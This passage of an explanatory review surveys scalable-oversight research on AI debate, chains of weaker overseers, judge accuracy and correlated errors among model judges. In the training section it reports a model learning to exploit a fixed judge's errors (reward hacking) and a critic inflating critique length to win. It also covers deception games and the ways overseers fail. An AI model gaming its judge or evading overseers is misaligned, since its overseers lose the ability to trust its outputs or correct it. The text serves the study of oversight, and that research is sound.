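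Extra computation for the overseer doesn't help much here. Suppose an argument has a million steps, exactly one of which is false, and checking a step costs a cent. If nobody has any idea where the flaw is, finding it takes about 500,000 checks on average, or $5,000. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half is no better, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw at each split, and the chance of guessing right every time is one in a million. With enough money to check every step, the debate would be unnecessary, because the debater could write out the whole argument and a checker could read it.

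Checking costs much less if the argument is robust, meaning that it fails only when many of its steps are false. If at least 1% of the steps have to be false before the conclusion fails, 300 random checks will find a false one 95% of the time, for $3. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small or robust enough to check. They believe many important decisions don't have such arguments. They also think the problem affects iterated amplification, which splits questions in much the same way.

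### Prover–estimator debate

One way around the problem is to stop splitting and require the complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest debater can always win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

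The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the splitting but changes the roles. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to split next and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last, simplest claim.

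In the final round, the prover's reward is

a × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives 0.9 and the prover says this is too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If the claim really has a 90% chance of being true, the prover's expected gain is zero. It can profit only by knowing something that the estimator's probability doesn't reflect.

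Having an estimator assign probabilities to subclaims removes the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with each other and imply that the main claim is false. The prover can't expect to gain by challenging any of them, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The honest side therefore only has to estimate reasonably where the flaw might be, instead of finding it as in earlier debates.

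But a dishonest estimator could give the same answer about a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. With 1,000 subclaims, it would be off by only 0.001 on each, so an honest prover would gain almost nothing by objecting.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion requires all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000. If it requires only that a majority of studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The prover must also be able to correctly determine whether each subclaim is true. If it can't, or if it has no stable argument, it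 may lose even when its conclusion is right. The method would then reject some good work, but this wouldn't help dishonest provers.

Under these conditions, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument splits. The estimator can limit any prover's average reward to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error η. A prover that is right half the time could therefore earn only about half as much as an honest one.

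Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's work as comparable to the prover's, but in their proof it can be far larger. The bound on the estimator's computation is proportional to q × 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each split. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. With ρ = 4 and five splits, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096. η must be even smaller to detect a difference of that size, so 1/η² adds a factor of at least 17 million. These are upper limits, and a real estimator might need much less. But the method improves on checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, and the bound grows very quickly with q.

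The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so no developer could follow it. Experiments would be needed to determine whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

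For oversight by weaker models, the proof's most important limitation is how it measures computation. It lets the estimator use the prover's abilities at every step, so the estimator is in effect a copy of the strong model with extra compute. A developer who doesn't trust the strong model might not want to rely on a copy of it, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a weaker estimator.

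## Experiments with weaker overseers

Researchers can test these proposals by having a weaker model oversee a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers know, and counting how often the overseer is right. Most of the experiments below change the overseer, its opponent or the form of the debate. Only a few give the same overseer more computation, which is the most direct test of amplification.

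### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. As in the Hex experiments, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

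Their hypothesis is that skill at any such game rises with general ability between two plateaus. If g is a model's general rating, its skill is

- E, when g is below g₁
- E + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E + α(g₂ − g₁), when g is above g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play sensibly, and one above g₂ plays as well as the game allows. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill.

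They first checked this on a version of Nim in which two players take turns counting upwards by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models were good enough to find the winning strategy. The fit was worse among the weaker models, perhaps because Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like in an answer.

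Results varied across the more realistic games. In Mafia, one model secretly plays a killer, and five others, the overseers, try to identify it through discussion and vote it out. Both sides' ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the overseers' rose faster, so general ability helped detection more than deception.

In the debate game, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models that defend opposite answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. Two other sets showed a similar pattern, and on the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much with capability. Each set contained only 20 questions.

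The remaining two games were about finding hidden flaws in programs and restraining another model in a role-play. General ability helped the attacker more in the programming game and the overseer more in the role-play.

### Chains of overseers

A developer could try to close a large gap in ability by using several overseers in a chain. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the total gap in general rating is G, the chain has n equal steps, and an overseer has an advantage of A points over an opponent of equal general ability. If general ability improves both roles point for point, the chance that every step succeeds is

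[1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Adding a step makes each contest more equal, but it also adds another contest that the overseer can lose. An overseer with an 800-point advantage beats an equally capable opponent 99% of the time. If the total capability gap is 1,200 points, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 58% with two, 75% with three and 83% with seven. Adding more than seven steps slowly lowers the chance of success.

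Engels and colleagues prove that if this built-in advantage, A, is zero, a single step is always best, though with a gap G of 1,200 points that step would succeed only 0.1% of the time. If A is very large, the best number of steps approaches G × ln 10/400, or about seven for this gap. Longer chains also help more if the overseer's skill grows faster with general ability than the opponent's does, as it did in Mafia and debate.

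They use the lines fitted to their games to predict how often the best chain would succeed when the final opponent is 400 points ahead of the first overseer. The figure is 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for debate, and about 10% for each of the other games. The debate figure is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

All these predictions are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair in the data was 400 points apart. Nobody ran an actual chain, and the formula assumes that failures at different steps are independent. The experiments compared different models instead of giving one model different amounts of compute. An amplified overseer would move up the same curve only if extra compute improved its play the way better training does.

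### Weaker models as judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the main experiments of 2024, which gave conflicting results. Khan and colleagues tested debates about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. This advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text, so much of it may have come from debaters quoting the text. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where weaker judges saw the same material as the debaters, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

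Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their experiments, a model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge that approves every answer scores badly.

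| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
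| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The small gain with gpt-oss-120B as critic and the slight drop with Qwen3.5-35B as critic were not statistically significant.

The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw a critique scored within 3 points of the critic and approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge and seemed to make it less careful. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could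 measure both conditions before relying on debate.

Continuing the debate past the first critique added almost no benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after the first critique as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested judges before and after they read a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One statement in each pair was true.

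| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of the judges could already answer at least 85% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a debate to help. Gemma had the most room to improve, but it ended up slightly worse than chance.

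Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why they began below chance. A person who dropped that belief and guessed would have been right about 50% of the time, so some of the gain may come from doubt rather than from recognising the better argument.

Weak judges may need a less adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. With the weakest judge, this format did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

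### Training against a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate stops a model in training from exploiting its judge's mistakes. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour.

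Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. Eight votes didn't prevent this, because the model learned to exploit the judge's consistent errors. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques and earned a reward as critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, versus 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that level as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

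An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the first model reply to the critique in an extra round made up for this. In this case, more computation partly replaced ability in the judge. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they rarely changed a verdict in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

In early runs, the critic learned to write very long critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it also rules out detailed explanations that might help the judge.

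### More computation for the same checker

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested what a fixed checker gains from more reasoning. Expert annotators spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Other models then marked the same steps. Each checker's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a checker that approves every step scores zero.

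| Checker | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.8 |

With high effort, the smaller gpt-oss model was a much better checker than the larger one with low effort, although the larger one had about nine times as much training compute. But the larger model gained even more from high effort and remained the better checker. Neither model at high effort matched GPT-5 at low effort. These results agree with Ord's objection that the stronger model can use extra compute too. The experiment used only three effort levels, which is too few to show where the gains level off.

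Voting was far less useful. Pandit and colleagues took between 4 and 16 low-effort judgments from gpt-oss-20B and used the majority verdict on each step. This was not meaningfully better than a single judgment, even with 16 votes. They suggest that checking a proof is a serial task, in which thinking more about each step helps more than many quick readings.

They also tried a simple form of decomposition. They asked for a verdict on every step of a solution, rather than for the first mistake, and took the first step marked wrong as the answer. This raised the scores of 12 of the 23 models and lowered those of the other 11. GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7, while Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Weak checkers tended to approve nearly every step, and splitting up the work doesn't help a checker that can't recognise a mistake in the step it is judging.

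Reasoning also seems to be a good use of compute when a checker selects among attempts. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that, for the same total compute, checkers that reasoned before scoring did better than checkers that scored directly, even though the reasoning left less compute for producing attempts. Combining different checkers can also help. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a combination of weak checkers did up to 8.5% better than the best one alone, while drawing more scores from each checker helped only modestly.

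These gains have to make up for the fact that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. The weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained obvious faults, such as contradictions, while the stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

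A developer who measured Qwen2.5-72B on the weaker model's work would therefore have overestimated its detection rate fourfold. Using a more capable checker did not always help either. On hard mathematics problems, the checkers' average accuracy on correct and wrong solutions levelled off at around 65%, even as they kept getting better at solving problems themselves. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which may leave overseers with less to check.

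A weak model might still be useful as a critic if the stronger model makes the final decision. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B criticise answers by Qwen3-8B, which then revised them. Alone, the small model solved 40.0% of 60 competition problems and the large one solved 71.7%. With the small model's criticism, the large one solved 75.0%, or two more problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16, rose from 86.7% to 90.0%.

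The benefit is smaller when the comparison accounts for compute. Each revised answer takes the strong model two tries, one before the criticism and one after. Eight revised answers gave 85.0% coverage on these problems, slightly less than the 86.7% from 16 unrevised ones. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, where Jin and colleagues used two Phi-4 models, eight revised answers gave 86.4% and 16 unrevised ones gave 83.8%. The weak critic may therefore have helped there, at least with a perfect checker.

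### Why votes from similar models add little

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if their errors are unrelated. To measure similarity, researchers therefore have to subtract this expected overlap of 82%. A standard measure is

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the two models are in fact right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, the mistakes of the more accurate ones were more similar, even when the models came from different developers.

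Judges also preferred models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was more accurate, 51% to 41%. The preference remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, and it appeared in all nine judges they tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap even more between models from the same developer. A company that uses its previous model to oversee its next one would have this problem.

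A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time. In one case, the errors of different judges are independent. In the other, one question in ten misleads every judge, and on the remaining questions each judge errs independently 11% of the time. A single judge's overall error rate is still 20%, but the majority's error rate is very different:

| Votes | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
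|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% |

When judges share errors, almost all of the benefit of voting comes from the first few votes. No number of votes brings the error rate below 10%, because a thousand judges get the misleading questions wrong just as one judge does.

Statisticians summarise this as an effective number of votes. If each vote has variance σ² and any two votes have correlation φ, the average of k votes has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Independent votes would give σ²/k, so k correlated votes are worth only

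k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. As k grows, this approaches 1/φ. In the example, φ is 0.44, so nine votes are worth two and no number of votes is worth more than 2.25.

Real panels of models do about as badly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

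Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences, but Kohli attributes less than a tenth of the shortfall to some items being harder than others. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges recovered little of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten open models, judging which of two answers was better, were equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

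Looking inside the models doesn't remove the overlap in their errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared models' stated verdicts with those of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate. Their errors were still at least as correlated as those of the stated verdicts.

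Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of judges suggest that variety matters more than size. They prompted some judges in each panel to hold false beliefs about the topic. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy under any voting or discussion rule. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate after discussing a debate, and correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones did. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion in panels of seven drawn from five different models, though these judges were also prompted with different personas, which may account for part of the difference.
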